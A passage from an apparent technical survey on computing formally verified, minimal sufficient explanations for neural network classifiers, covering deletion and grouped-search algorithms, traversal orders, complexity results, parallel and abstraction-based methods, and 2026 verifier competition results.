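| | 1 | None | (0.55, 1.45, 1.45) | Keep 1 |

The first order gives {2, 3} and the second gives {1}, so the size of the explanation depends on the order. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with feature 1 give {2, 3} and the other four give {1}. Features tried early are the easiest to free because almost all the other features are still fixed.

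For every explanation X, there is an order of features that leads the algorithm to X. If the algorithm first tries all the features outside X, it frees every one of them, because X stays fixed throughout, and it then has to keep all of X. The right order therefore produces a smallest explanation in one traversal, but choosing that order requires knowing which features matter. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, since the explanation is supposed to provide that information.

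### When a query times out

A verifier with a time limit can't always meet the third requirement. Huang and Marques-Silva treat a timeout as if the verifier had found an adversarial example, so the feature stays fixed. The explanation is still sufficient, because the algorithm frees a feature only after a proof. It may not be minimal, because a feature kept after a timeout may be unnecessary.

Suppose the algorithm tests the features in the order 3, 2, 1, and the query for feature 2 times out. The algorithm keeps feature 2, and then keeps feature 1 because an adversarial example exists when only feature 2 is fixed. The result is {1, 2}, which is sufficient at radius 0.45, but feature 2 is unnecessary. A program can record which features it kept because of a timeout and retest them with a longer time limit.

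Huang and Marques-Silva say this result holds whenever the third requirement fails, which is too broad. A verifier that wrongly reports a proof also violates that requirement, and its error can make the explanation insufficient. The result holds only if the verifier reports that it has no answer.

An experiment in *VeriX* shows how much inconclusive answers can enlarge an explanation. It compares a complete verifier, limited to 300 seconds per query, with DeepPoly, which computes bounds but never splits the problem. The table gives averages per image for networks that classify handwritten digits and traffic signs.

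| Images | l∞ radius | Pixels, complete verifier | Pixels, bounds only | Seconds, complete verifier | Seconds, bounds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.05 | 180.6 | 330.8 | 174.8 | 106.1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.005 | 357.0 | 385.2 | 853.9 | 858.4 |

On the digits, explanations computed with bounds alone are 83 percent larger. On the traffic signs, they are only 8 percent larger, probably because the radius is a tenth the size and simple bounds can answer most queries. The paper says the incomplete method takes less time, but it was no faster on the traffic signs.

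### The first experiment on collision-avoidance networks

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the deletion algorithm on 45 publicly available networks from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, five classes and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Huang and Marques-Silva computed explanations for three random inputs per network, at radii of 0.05 and 0.1. They used the verifier Marabou with a limit of 4,800 seconds per query, on a computer with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory.

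Earlier exact methods had handled about 20 ReLUs, less than a tenth as many. Computing explanations took longer at radius 0.1 than at 0.05 because the verifier had to search a larger region. The experiment showed that progress in verification directly improves the computation of explanations.

However, the problem is much easier with only five features. Each explanation takes five queries, whereas a small image takes hundreds. There are just 32 sets of features, so checking them all would take about six times as many queries. The traversal order matters little because no explanation can have more than five features, which is few enough for a person to read easily. Huang and Marques-Silva also proposed an algorithm for inputs with many features, QuickXplain, but did not use it here because their initial tests indicated that it would need more queries than deletion. The tested inputs were random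 points in the networks' input space, so they may not resemble real encounters between aircraft.

### Choosing the traversal order

With hundreds of pixels, the order in which the deletion algorithm tries them has a large effect. *VeriX* ranks pixels by sensitivity. For each pixel, it changes that pixel alone, runs the network once, and records how far the confidence in the current class falls. It sets the pixel to zero for traffic signs and inverts its brightness for digits, where the background is already zero. The deletion algorithm then tries the pixels from least to most sensitive.

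In the running example, the gap 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ can serve as the confidence in class 1. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers it by 4, while setting x₂ or x₃ to 0 raises it by 1. The order is therefore 2, 3, 1, which gives the smaller explanation, {1}.

The experiment compared this order with random ones, at the same radii as in the previous table.

| Images | Pixels, sensitivity order | Pixels, random order | Seconds, sensitivity order | Seconds, random order |
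|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 180.6 | 294.2 | 174.8 | 157.5 |
| Traffic signs | 357.0 | 383.5 | 853.9 | 814.2 |

The researchers also tried 100 random orders for each of the first ten digit images. The sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation than any of them. On traffic signs, however, it reduced the average size by only 7 percent.

The ranking ignores the radius and tests each pixel in only one direction. In the running example, feature 2 ranks as harmless because lowering it to 0 increases the gap, but raising it reduces the gap. A more negative coefficient would make feature 2 more dangerous but move it even earlier in the order.

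VeriX+, the successor system that Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, corrects both faults. It lets one feature at a time vary by up to ε in both directions, and uses a verifier's bounding step to compute a lower bound on the logit of the current class. Features with the highest bounds come first. At radius 0.45, the corresponding bounds on the gap in the running example are 0.2 for feature 1 and 1.55 for each of the others, so the order is again 2, 3, 1. The lower bound for the current class doesn't account for how far the rival logits can rise, but Wu and colleagues found that using it alone gave the best order in practice.

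The next table compares the two orders when the algorithm tries one pixel at a time. The sizes are averages over the first 100 test images, excluding those where the network is locally robust. The radius is 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for the others.

| Network | Pixels in the image | Explanation, sensitivity order | Explanation, bound order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dense | 784 | 186.7 | 179.5 |
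| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 105.7 | 100.8 |
| Traffic signs, dense | 1,024 | 529.4 | 333.6 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 569.0 | 355.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, dense | 1,024 | 588.9 | 465.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | 1,024 | 664.8 | 553.5 |

The bound order shortens explanations by about 37 percent on traffic signs, but by less than 5 percent on digits. Wu and colleagues suspect that the digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible, which is plausible, but nobody computed the smallest ones. Both rankings also score each feature separately, so they miss features that matter only in combination.

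### Freeing several features with one query

The deletion algorithm makes 1,024 queries on a 1,024-pixel image, most of them about features it could have handled in groups. To handle a group, a query has to free all its features at once, because features that pass separately may not pass together. In the running example at radius 0.45, features 1 and 2 each pass alone, but together they form a contrastive explanation.

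The binary search in VeriX+ splits the ordered list of features in half and uses the verifier to check whether it can free the entire first half. If so, it frees that half and checks the second. If not, it splits the first half again and finishes with it before checking the second. A single feature that fails the check stays fixed.

The search returns the same explanation as deletion does with the same feature order. If the verifier proves that a group of features can be free, deletion would have freed each of them in turn, because fixing more features never creates an adversarial example. If the proof fails, the search narrows to individual features in the original order.

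Two queries are enough for a locally robust decision. When every feature has to stay fixed, the search uses extra queries testing groups of features that it then has to split. In that case, the recurrence that Wu and colleagues derive gives 1,295 queries for a 784-pixel image, compared with 784 for plain deletion.

### QuickXplain and dichotomic search

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for analysing contradictory constraints, also splits the list into halves. It first checks whether fixing only the first half is sufficient. If so, it frees the whole second half. Otherwise, it keeps the first half fixed and applies the same procedure to the second half to find which features there must stay fixed. It then applies the procedure to the first half, with only those features from the second half fixed.

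*Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) reports that even experts struggled to see why the recursion gives a minimal set. Junker's paper contained no proof, so Rodler supplied one. The proof assumes that every query gets a correct answer and that adding elements to a valid set keeps it valid, which is true of sufficient sets.

Dichotomic search mirrors the binary search for contrastive explanations described earlier. It finds the shortest initial part of the list that is sufficient when fixed, keeps the last feature in that part and frees every feature after it. It repeats this until the kept features are sufficient by themselves. Izza and colleagues adapted this method mainly as a basis for parallel computation.

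Both methods discard features from the end of the list first, so they return the same set as deletion in reverse order. The table shows the number of queries each method makes on the running example, using whichever feature order produces the set in question.

| Method | Queries to find {1} | Queries to find {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 | 3 |
| Binary search of VeriX+ | 2 | 4 |
| QuickXplain | 2 | 4 |
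| Dichotomic search | 2 | 3 |

Compared with plain deletion, the grouped methods need one query fewer when the explanation is small, and the same number or one more when it is large. The pattern is the same with more features. Dichotomic search, like its contrastive counterpart, needs roughly k log₂ m queries to find k of the m features. For 784 pixels, that is more than deletion's 784 queries once the explanation has more than about 80 pixels. Izza and colleagues acknowledge that explanations often contain 65 to 75 percent of the features, and that deletion is then likely to need fewer queries. They hoped for an advantage on smaller explanations, down to 15 percent, but 15 percent of 784 pixels is 118, for which k log₂ m is about 1,130. Wu and colleagues note that, in the published experiments, dichotomic search always made more queries than there were features. They attribute this to the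 search restarting from the beginning of the list after each feature it finds.

QuickXplain does better. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) states that its worst case grows in proportion to k log(m/k) when it splits the list in half, and that any other split is worse. But when every feature must stay fixed, the version by Huang and Marques-Silva makes 2m − 1 queries, or 1,567 for a 784-pixel image.

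No way of grouping features can avoid this problem entirely. An explanation with k of the m features could be any set of that size, and t yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵗ possibilities. The worst case therefore takes at least log₂ of the number of such sets, which *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) shows is also of the order of k log(m/k). For a 784-pixel image, this minimum is about 75 queries when the explanation has 10 pixels, about 430 when it has 100, and 779 when it has 392, which is only five fewer than plain deletion needs. The bound assumes that the algorithm uses only the yes-or-no answers. An adversarial example gives more information, because at least one of the features it changes has to stay fixed.

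### How much time grouping saves

The measured savings are larger than in these worst cases. The next table gives the average seconds per explanation in Wu and colleagues' experiments with the bound order.

| Network | One pixel at a time | Binary search | QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dense | 70.6 | 28.4 | 32.2 |
| Digits, convolutional | 295.8 | 42.0 | 47.4 |
| Traffic signs, dense | 437.7 | 149.7 | 196.1 |
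| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,430.8 | 251.0 | 330.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, dense | 354.9 | 238.8 | 316.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | 1,152.8 | 371.1 | 482.2 |

On the last network, more than half the pixels stay fixed, yet binary search takes only a third of the time. A good order puts most of the unnecessary features together at the front of the list, where a few queries can free hundreds of them, whereas the worst-case analysis allows for necessary features that could be anywhere in the list.

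All three columns also include an improvement to the individual query. To show that the class cannot change, VeriX+ checks each rival class separately. It starts with the class that has the second-highest logit, where an adversarial example is most likely, and stops as soon as it finds one. With pixels tested one at a time in the older sensitivity order, this change reduced the average time on the convolutional traffic-sign network from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

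The QuickXplain in the table is a modified version. If it cannot free the first half of a list, it tries to free the entire second half before examining the first half more closely. It therefore departs from the given order and can return a different explanation. With the sensitivity order, this reduced the average explanation on the convolutional traffic-sign network from 569 to 506 pixels. There is little reason to use it when the order is already good. With the bound order, it saved less than one pixel on every network and took 13 to 33 percent longer than binary search.

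Wu and colleagues say that their version makes fewer queries than Huang and Marques-Silva's, but in the worst case the difference is one query. When the decision is locally robust, the older version makes fewer queries because it checks the empty set first and stops there, after one query, while the newer version needs ten for a 784-pixel image.

The dense networks in the table have between 784 and 3,072 inputs but only 20 ReLUs, and exact methods could already explain networks with at least that many ReLUs in 2018. The networks in the collision-avoidance experiment have 300 ReLUs but only five inputs.

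## Why the computation is expensive

The time needed to compute an explanation is roughly the number of verifier calls times the average time per call. More features mean more calls, while a larger network or radius usually makes each call slower. The experiments described so far mostly kept one of these factors small. The collision-avoidance networks needed only five calls per explanation, with a generous time limit for each. Small networks for handwritten digits need up to 784 calls, but each takes a fraction of a second. An accurate image classifier takes many pixels as input and has many ReLUs, so it needs many calls and each one is slow.

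### How hard a single call can be

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The question of whether a network has an adversarial example within a given radius is in NP because a computer can check a proposed example by running the network on it. The question is also NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question in NP. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and Sälzer and Lange (2021). No known algorithm answers NP-complete questions quickly in every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

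A benchmark from the 2026 verification competition shows where the difficulty comes from. Ladner and colleagues describe how it turns logical formulas into ReLU networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. For each variable, the network has two ReLUs and one input between 0 and 1. It also has one ReLU for each clause.

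One way to build such a network is to give the ReLU for "a or not b or c" the input b − a − c. It outputs 1 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other seven. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The second output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring the second output to be at most 0 rules out fractional values. A verifier that can determine whether both conditions can be met at once can therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

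NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many large instances are easy. The benchmark contains 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the competing verifiers solved every one.

A set of features is sufficient if no adversarial example exists when those features are held fixed. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that checking sufficiency is coNP-complete for ReLU networks with yes-or-no features. One adversarial example proves that a set is not sufficient, but there may be no short proof that a set is sufficient.

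### Why a smallest explanation is harder than a minimal one

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation with one robustness check per feature, so the task is hard only because the checks are hard. Finding an explanation is at least as hard as verifying local robustness, because the explanation is empty exactly when the classifier is locally robust.

A fast verifier would not be enough to find a smallest explanation quickly. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 10 pixels from 784, and no known method avoids searching among such sets in the worst case. Barceló and colleagues compare three types of classifier with yes-or-no features. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The decision diagrams here generalize decision trees.

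| Question | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the questions that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question in a single step. Someone who claims that a decision has a 10-pixel explanation can name the pixels, but checking the claim still means ruling out every adversarial example that leaves those pixels unchanged. The question has the form "is there a set of pixels such that, for every input, the predicted class stays the same?", and the switch from "is there" to "for every" makes it harder than NP.

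A small contrastive explanation involves no such switch. One adversarial example is enough to prove that changing 10 pixels can change the class, because it shows which pixels changed and what the new class is. This is why the problem in the last row of the table is only NP-complete for ReLU networks.

For linear classifiers, even the smallest explanation is easy to find. In the running example at an l∞ radius of 0.45, the gap 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ is 2, and features 1, 2 and 3 can reduce it by at most 1.8, 0.45 and 0.45. One can find the smallest explanation by fixing the features that can reduce the gap most, until the others can no longer reduce it by more than 2. Fixing feature 1 is enough, since the other two can reduce the gap by only 0.9 together. In a neural network, how much one feature can reduce the gap depends on the values of the others, so this ranking is not reliable.

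For the decision diagrams, checking a set is fast, but finding a smallest one is still NP-complete. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding a smallest set is NP-hard even for ordinary decision trees.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the result for ReLU networks to continuous features and a limited radius. A continuous input could need an unlimited number of decimal places, so the paper instead uses a list of which ReLUs are active as the proof. Given that list, the network is linear and a standard method can find the input. The paper also considers a much weaker definition, in which every free feature takes one fixed value, such as black. Checking a set then takes one run of the network, but finding a smallest set is still NP-complete.

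Approximating the smallest explanation is also hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that for n features, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to guarantee a size within a factor of n^(1/2 − δ) of the smallest, for any δ above 0. For an image with 784 features, that factor is about 28 when δ is small. This gives a rough idea of how loose a guarantee would have to be, although the theorem describes growth with n, not images of one particular size. If the class has to stay the same only with high probability, finding a smallest set is NP^PP-hard. PP covers problems such as deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs meet a condition. Bassan, Eliav and Gur acknowledge that these results do not limit how quickly a heuristic can find a short explanation with no guarantee of how close it is to the smallest.

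### SwiftXplain: running calls in parallel

Since most algorithms settle for a minimal explanation, the number of calls is manageable in principle. The practical problem is that deletion makes the calls one after another, and each depends on earlier results. Izza and colleagues developed SwiftXplain, a parallel version of the dichotomic search described earlier, to run many calls at once.

The algorithm maintains a set of features it has decided to keep and an ordered list of undecided features. With q processors, it works as follows:

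1. It picks up to q evenly spaced positions in the list. For each position, one processor checks whether fixing the kept features and all undecided features up to that position is sufficient.
2. It finds the earliest position where the answer is yes. Every later position must also give yes, so the algorithm stops any calls still running there.
3. It repeats the search between that position and the last one that gave no, until only one feature is left.
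4. It then continues as dichotomic search does, keeping that feature, freeing every feature after it and repeating the search among those before it.

With 60 processors and 784 pixels, the first round narrows the search to at most 13 pixels and the second finds the one to keep. An ordinary binary search would need about ten calls in sequence.

This still finds only one necessary feature at a time, which is slow if the explanation contains hundreds. SwiftXplain therefore switches to a different test once fewer than three quarters of the features remain undecided. It assigns each of the last q undecided features to its own processor, which tries to free that feature while all the other kept and undecided features stay fixed. If every processor finds an adversarial example, all q features are necessary and the algorithm keeps them all at once. As in deletion, freeing other features later cannot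 make any of them unnecessary.

If some of the features can be freed, the algorithm frees only one, chosen at random, because it may not be possible to free them all together. With 60 processors, one round of this test can therefore settle 60 features or only one.

In the running example at radius 0.45, suppose the order is 2, 3, 1 and there are three processors. They test {2}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, and only {2} is insufficient, so feature 3 must stay fixed and feature 1 becomes free. Only feature 2 is now undecided, so the algorithm switches to the second test. Freeing feature 2 allows the adversarial example (0.55, 1.45, 1), so feature 2 must also stay fixed, and the explanation is {2, 3}.

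### What the SwiftXplain experiment shows

Izza and colleagues compared SwiftXplain with deletion on 25 images for each of six networks. The largest digit network had about 10,000 neurons, and the largest traffic-sign network had about 95,000. Both algorithms used the sensitivity order and the complete verifier MN-BaB, with a four-hour limit per image. The radius varied between networks, so the table's rows are not directly comparable.

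| Network | Pixels, deletion | Pixels, SwiftXplain | Mean seconds, deletion | Mean seconds, SwiftXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, dense | 448 | 447 | 63.1 | 12.2 |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 309 | 313 | 65.1 | 16.2 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | None finished | 174 | None finished | 4,449.4 |
| Digits, small dense | 177 | 180 | 220.4 | 85.1 |
| Digits, dense | 231 | 229 | 150.6 | 136.8 |
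| Digits, convolutional | None finished | 116 | None finished | 5,132.8 |

Where both algorithms finished, SwiftXplain was between 1.1 and 5.2 times as fast as the other. Their explanations are almost the same size, so SwiftXplain does not gain speed by returning worse ones.

However, SwiftXplain ran on 60 processor cores and deletion on two, one of which only ran the controlling script. Multiplying the elapsed time by the number of cores gives the computing time each algorithm reserved. Some cores were probably idle part of the time, so these figures are upper limits on the work done.

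| Network | Speed-up | Core-minutes, deletion | Core-minutes, SwiftXplain | Group tests that kept all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, dense | 5.2 | 2.1 | 12.2 | 77.4% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 4.0 | 2.2 | 16.2 | 39.7% |
| Digits, small dense | 2.6 | 7.3 | 85.1 | 15.5% |
| Digits, dense | 1.1 | 5.0 | 136.8 | 11.5% |

On the dense digit network, SwiftXplain reserved 27 times as much computing time as deletion but finished only 9 percent sooner. The difference between networks is largely due to how often a group test confirmed a whole batch of features (last column). Most tests did so on the dense traffic-sign network, but nearly nine in ten failed on the dense digit network, and each failure removed only one feature. SwiftXplain needed 183 rounds of up to 60 calls each on the digit network, so it may have made several thousand calls, compared with 784 for deletion.

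SwiftXplain is useful to someone waiting for a single explanation. When there are many images to explain, running deletion on several at once is more efficient. On the dense digit network, 60 cores could explain 30 images by deletion in about three minutes, using two cores per image. SwiftXplain would need about 68 minutes to explain them one after another.

The strongest evidence for SwiftXplain comes from the convolutional networks, where deletion finished none of the 50 images within four hours and SwiftXplain finished all of them. SwiftXplain averaged 74 minutes for a traffic sign and a little over 85 for a digit. However, it reserved about 74 and 86 core-hours per image, respectively, while deletion had at most 8, so the comparison does not show whether deletion would have finished with the same computing resources.

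In the published figures, a round of SwiftXplain took about 100 seconds on these two networks. If a single call took that long, deletion would need roughly 22 hours for a 784-pixel digit and 28 hours for a 1,024-pixel traffic sign. With two cores, that is 44 and 57 core-hours, fewer than SwiftXplain reserved.

The true time could be much shorter, because 100 seconds is the duration of a parallel round, which may have to wait for its slowest relevant call. On the four smaller networks, a round took about three to four times as long as one of deletion's calls. At the same ratio, deletion would take between 5 and 10 hours per image here. Deletion's early calls are also usually easy, because they free only a few pixels. But since deletion timed out, it must have averaged more than 18 seconds per call on the digits and 14 on the traffic signs.

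Izza and colleagues list several improvements that could make calls to the verifier faster. Their program ran each call on a single core and did not reuse work from earlier calls. They also ran the verifier without graphics processors, which most leading verifiers now use.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition contained 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, on a machine with one graphics processor. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

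The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. A problem counts as solved if the verifier proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Seconds allowed per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 100% |
| Dense image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 | 84.4% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 80.0% |
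| Residual network, TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 | 88.5% |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 on average | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters doesn't predict difficulty well. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG16, but fewer than two thirds of those on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which fixes the sign of most ReLUs' inputs. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks also exclude images that simple bounds could already verify, so results on unselected images would be better.

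Simple bounds alone are not enough for most of the remaining problems. The competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting the problem. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, so most proofs needed some form of the more computationally intensive search.

That search is still getting faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes a report from the α,β-CROWN team that a new technique for discarding parts of the search more than halved the running time on one group of control problems. Such gains help, but in the worst case the running time doubles with each additional ReLU the verifier has to split, so a verifier that is twice as fast can split only one more ReLU in the same time.

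Verifiers can now handle activation functions other than ReLU. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 power-grid problems that involve sigmoid and trigonometric functions. These functions are harder to split than a ReLU, which divides into two straight lines, because the verifier still has to approximate a curve on each side of the split. Networks with binary activations also remain difficult. On 45 such traffic-sign problems, α,β-CROWN found 36 adversarial examples, but no verifier proved any image robust.

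Errors are still a concern when one explanation relies on hundreds of answers. The competition organizers marked one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

### The effect of the radius

For a given network, a larger radius leaves more ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative, so proving robustness becomes harder. Past a certain radius, adversarial examples are common enough for an attack to find one quickly. The slowest calls tend to be at radii in between, near the point where the network stops being robust.

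Explanation algorithms make many of their verifier calls in this difficult range. They free features until freeing any other would allow an adversarial example, so their later calls check regions close to the limit of the network's robustness. A verifier that handles most ordinary robustness problems may therefore still perform poorly when used to compute explanations for the same network.

One set of results from the 2026 competition seems to show that a larger radius makes verification easier. Ladner and colleagues report how often α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds on networks trained to be provably robust. Each row covers 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

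| l∞ radius | Network | Correctly classified | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

However, these are different networks, each trained for its own radius. Training for the larger radius makes a network easier to verify but much less accurate. At the smaller radius, widening the network more than doubles the number of timeouts but improves accuracy by less than two percentage points.

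About 5 percent of the calls timed out across these four networks and two for TinyImageNet. Even at that low rate, a program computing an explanation for a 1,024-pixel image would spend about 14 hours on the timed-out calls alone. The real rate could be higher or lower, because the calls for an explanation hold some pixels fixed.

### How far this is from models in wide use

The networks that researchers have explained are generally smaller than those that verifiers can check, because computing one explanation requires so many verifier calls. For example, VGG16 takes images of 50,176 pixels. Testing each pixel separately would take about 14 hours at one second per call and 58 days at 100 seconds. Grouping pixels would help only if most of them turned out to be unnecessary.

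Proving that an explanation is minimal often becomes impractical first, because it requires an adversarial example for every feature that stays fixed. De Palma and colleagues found that for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, finding even one such example can quickly become infeasible. One of their networks has about 230,000 ReLUs but only classifies handwritten digits.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are even harder to verify. The two in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a version that is easier to verify. They classify only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the competition tests them at a radius of just 1/255. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result warrants caution because the benchmark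 excludes images for which an attack found adversarial examples, so it might not expose false proofs. ACT solved only 24.5 percent of the CIFAR-100 problems.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to two language models, BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). The method checks whether the output stays the same when the numerical representations of the words change very slightly. It multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor chosen through experiments, so its results are not strict proofs. A factor of 2 eliminated the false guarantees found in tests but lowered the share of certified cases at a radius of 0.002 from 54 to 40 percent.

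GPT-2 was released in 2019 and is tiny by current standards. GPT-3, released a year later, has 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG16 and over two million times as many as the vision transformers in the 2026 competition. Several later open language models are even larger. No verifier in the competition was tested on a model anywhere near the size of GPT-3, and a distance-restricted explanation would require many robustness checks for every answer.

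## Larger networks through weaker guarantees

On large networks, proving that an explanation is minimal usually becomes impractical before proving that it is sufficient does. Exact methods can fail even on modest networks if the radius is large. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX failed on most of the image classification cases when run on networks with 200 neurons per hidden layer and a radius that covered each feature's whole range.

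The three methods in this section still prove sufficiency but give up some of the proof of minimality, at least for part of the computation. Other work makes different concessions. ViTaX (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, 2026) guarantees only that changing the free features cannot make one chosen class overtake the current one, for example "60 kph" overtaking "stop", so the prediction could still change to a third class. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) restricts the network instead. For additive models with a suitable structure, it reduces the number of verifier calls from exponential in the worst case to linear, but it does not help with existing networks.

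### Abstraction and refinement

Bassan and colleagues first explain a smaller network, whose output for each class is a range instead of a single number. To build it, they look for neurons that behave alike over the region, such as sigmoid neurons that all output nearly 1. They remove these neurons and add to the next layer the whole interval of values the neurons could have contributed. The original network's logits therefore always lie inside the smaller network's ranges.

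Suppose that, with the features in X fixed, the bottom of the current class's range is above the top of every other class's range for all allowed inputs. The original logits lie within those ranges, so the original network also returns the current class, and X is sufficient for the original network too. X can also be sufficient for the original network when the ranges overlap, so the converse does not hold.

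A toy network from the paper shows both cases. It has three inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and two classes, and it assigns (0, 1, 1) to class 2.

| Network | Fixed features | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 3 | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
| All three hidden neurons merged | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
| All three hidden neurons merged | 3 | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No |
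| Two hidden neurons merged | 3 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

Feature 3 alone is sufficient for the original network, but this cannot be proved using the smallest network. Restoring one neuron makes the proof possible. The example uses a simplified merging method that multiplies one shared interval by the sum of the neurons' weights. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not sound in general, but it works here because every weight is positive. Weights of 1 and −1 would sum to zero, so the merged result would not reflect any difference between the two neurons' values.

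The full algorithm tries to free the features one at a time, as deletion does, but it handles each feature in stages:

1. Build a network with 10 percent of the neurons and try to prove that the feature can be free.
2. If the proof succeeds, free the feature.
3. If it fails, take the input that caused the failure and run the original network on it. If the class changes, keep the feature fixed.
4. If the class does not change, the failure came from the merging. Restore another 10 percent of the neurons and try the proof again.

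The last stage uses the original network. Every free feature is supported by a proof and every fixed feature by a real adversarial example, so the resulting set is minimal as well as sufficient. Deletion finds the same set when it uses the same traversal order. Stopping the algorithm early still gives a sufficient set, though a larger one.

The minimality proof assumes that the verifier reaches a definite answer on the original network, but in practice it may not. Two of the three main test networks use sigmoid neurons, so they are not among the piecewise-linear networks that a verifier can solve exactly. When bounds are too loose, a feature can stay fixed even though no adversarial example has been found.

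### What abstraction saves

Bassan and colleagues compared the algorithm with plain deletion, using the CORA verifier for both. The explanation sizes below are for time limits of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs. The running times come from a separate comparison over 100 images.

| Images | l∞ radius | Pixels, deletion | Pixels, abstraction | Mean seconds, deletion | Mean seconds, abstraction |
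|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01 | 408.7 | 204.4 | 207.8 | 122.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.001 | 448.7 | 308.2 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 502.4 | 230.6 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

The explanations are smaller because of the time limit. Both methods converge to the same set, but deletion has more pixels left to test when time runs out. The real gain is that running times are 36 to 56 percent shorter. The gain is largest on traffic signs, where a query takes 1.9 seconds on average with 10 percent of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90 percent. On digits, the same reduction in neurons only cuts the time from 0.25 to 0.08 seconds.

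Refining the abstraction works better than staying at one level. On digits, the best fixed level tested, a network with half the neurons, gave explanations of 285.5 pixels at the time limit, compared with 204.4 for the full algorithm.

Whether the advantage grows with the size of the network is less clear. Bassan and colleagues expect larger savings on larger models, but on three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size the method reduced the running time by 29, 25 and 29 percent. The radii are also small. VeriX used a radius of 0.05 on digits, five times the radius used here. In this experiment, the average digit explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels as the radius increased from 0.007 to 0.012.

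In the same tests, only 25 percent of the explanations from Anchors, a heuristic tool, were sufficient within the radius on digits, 17 percent on traffic signs and 3 percent on CIFAR-10. Anchors took about a second or less per image.

### FaVeX: features the verifier cannot settle

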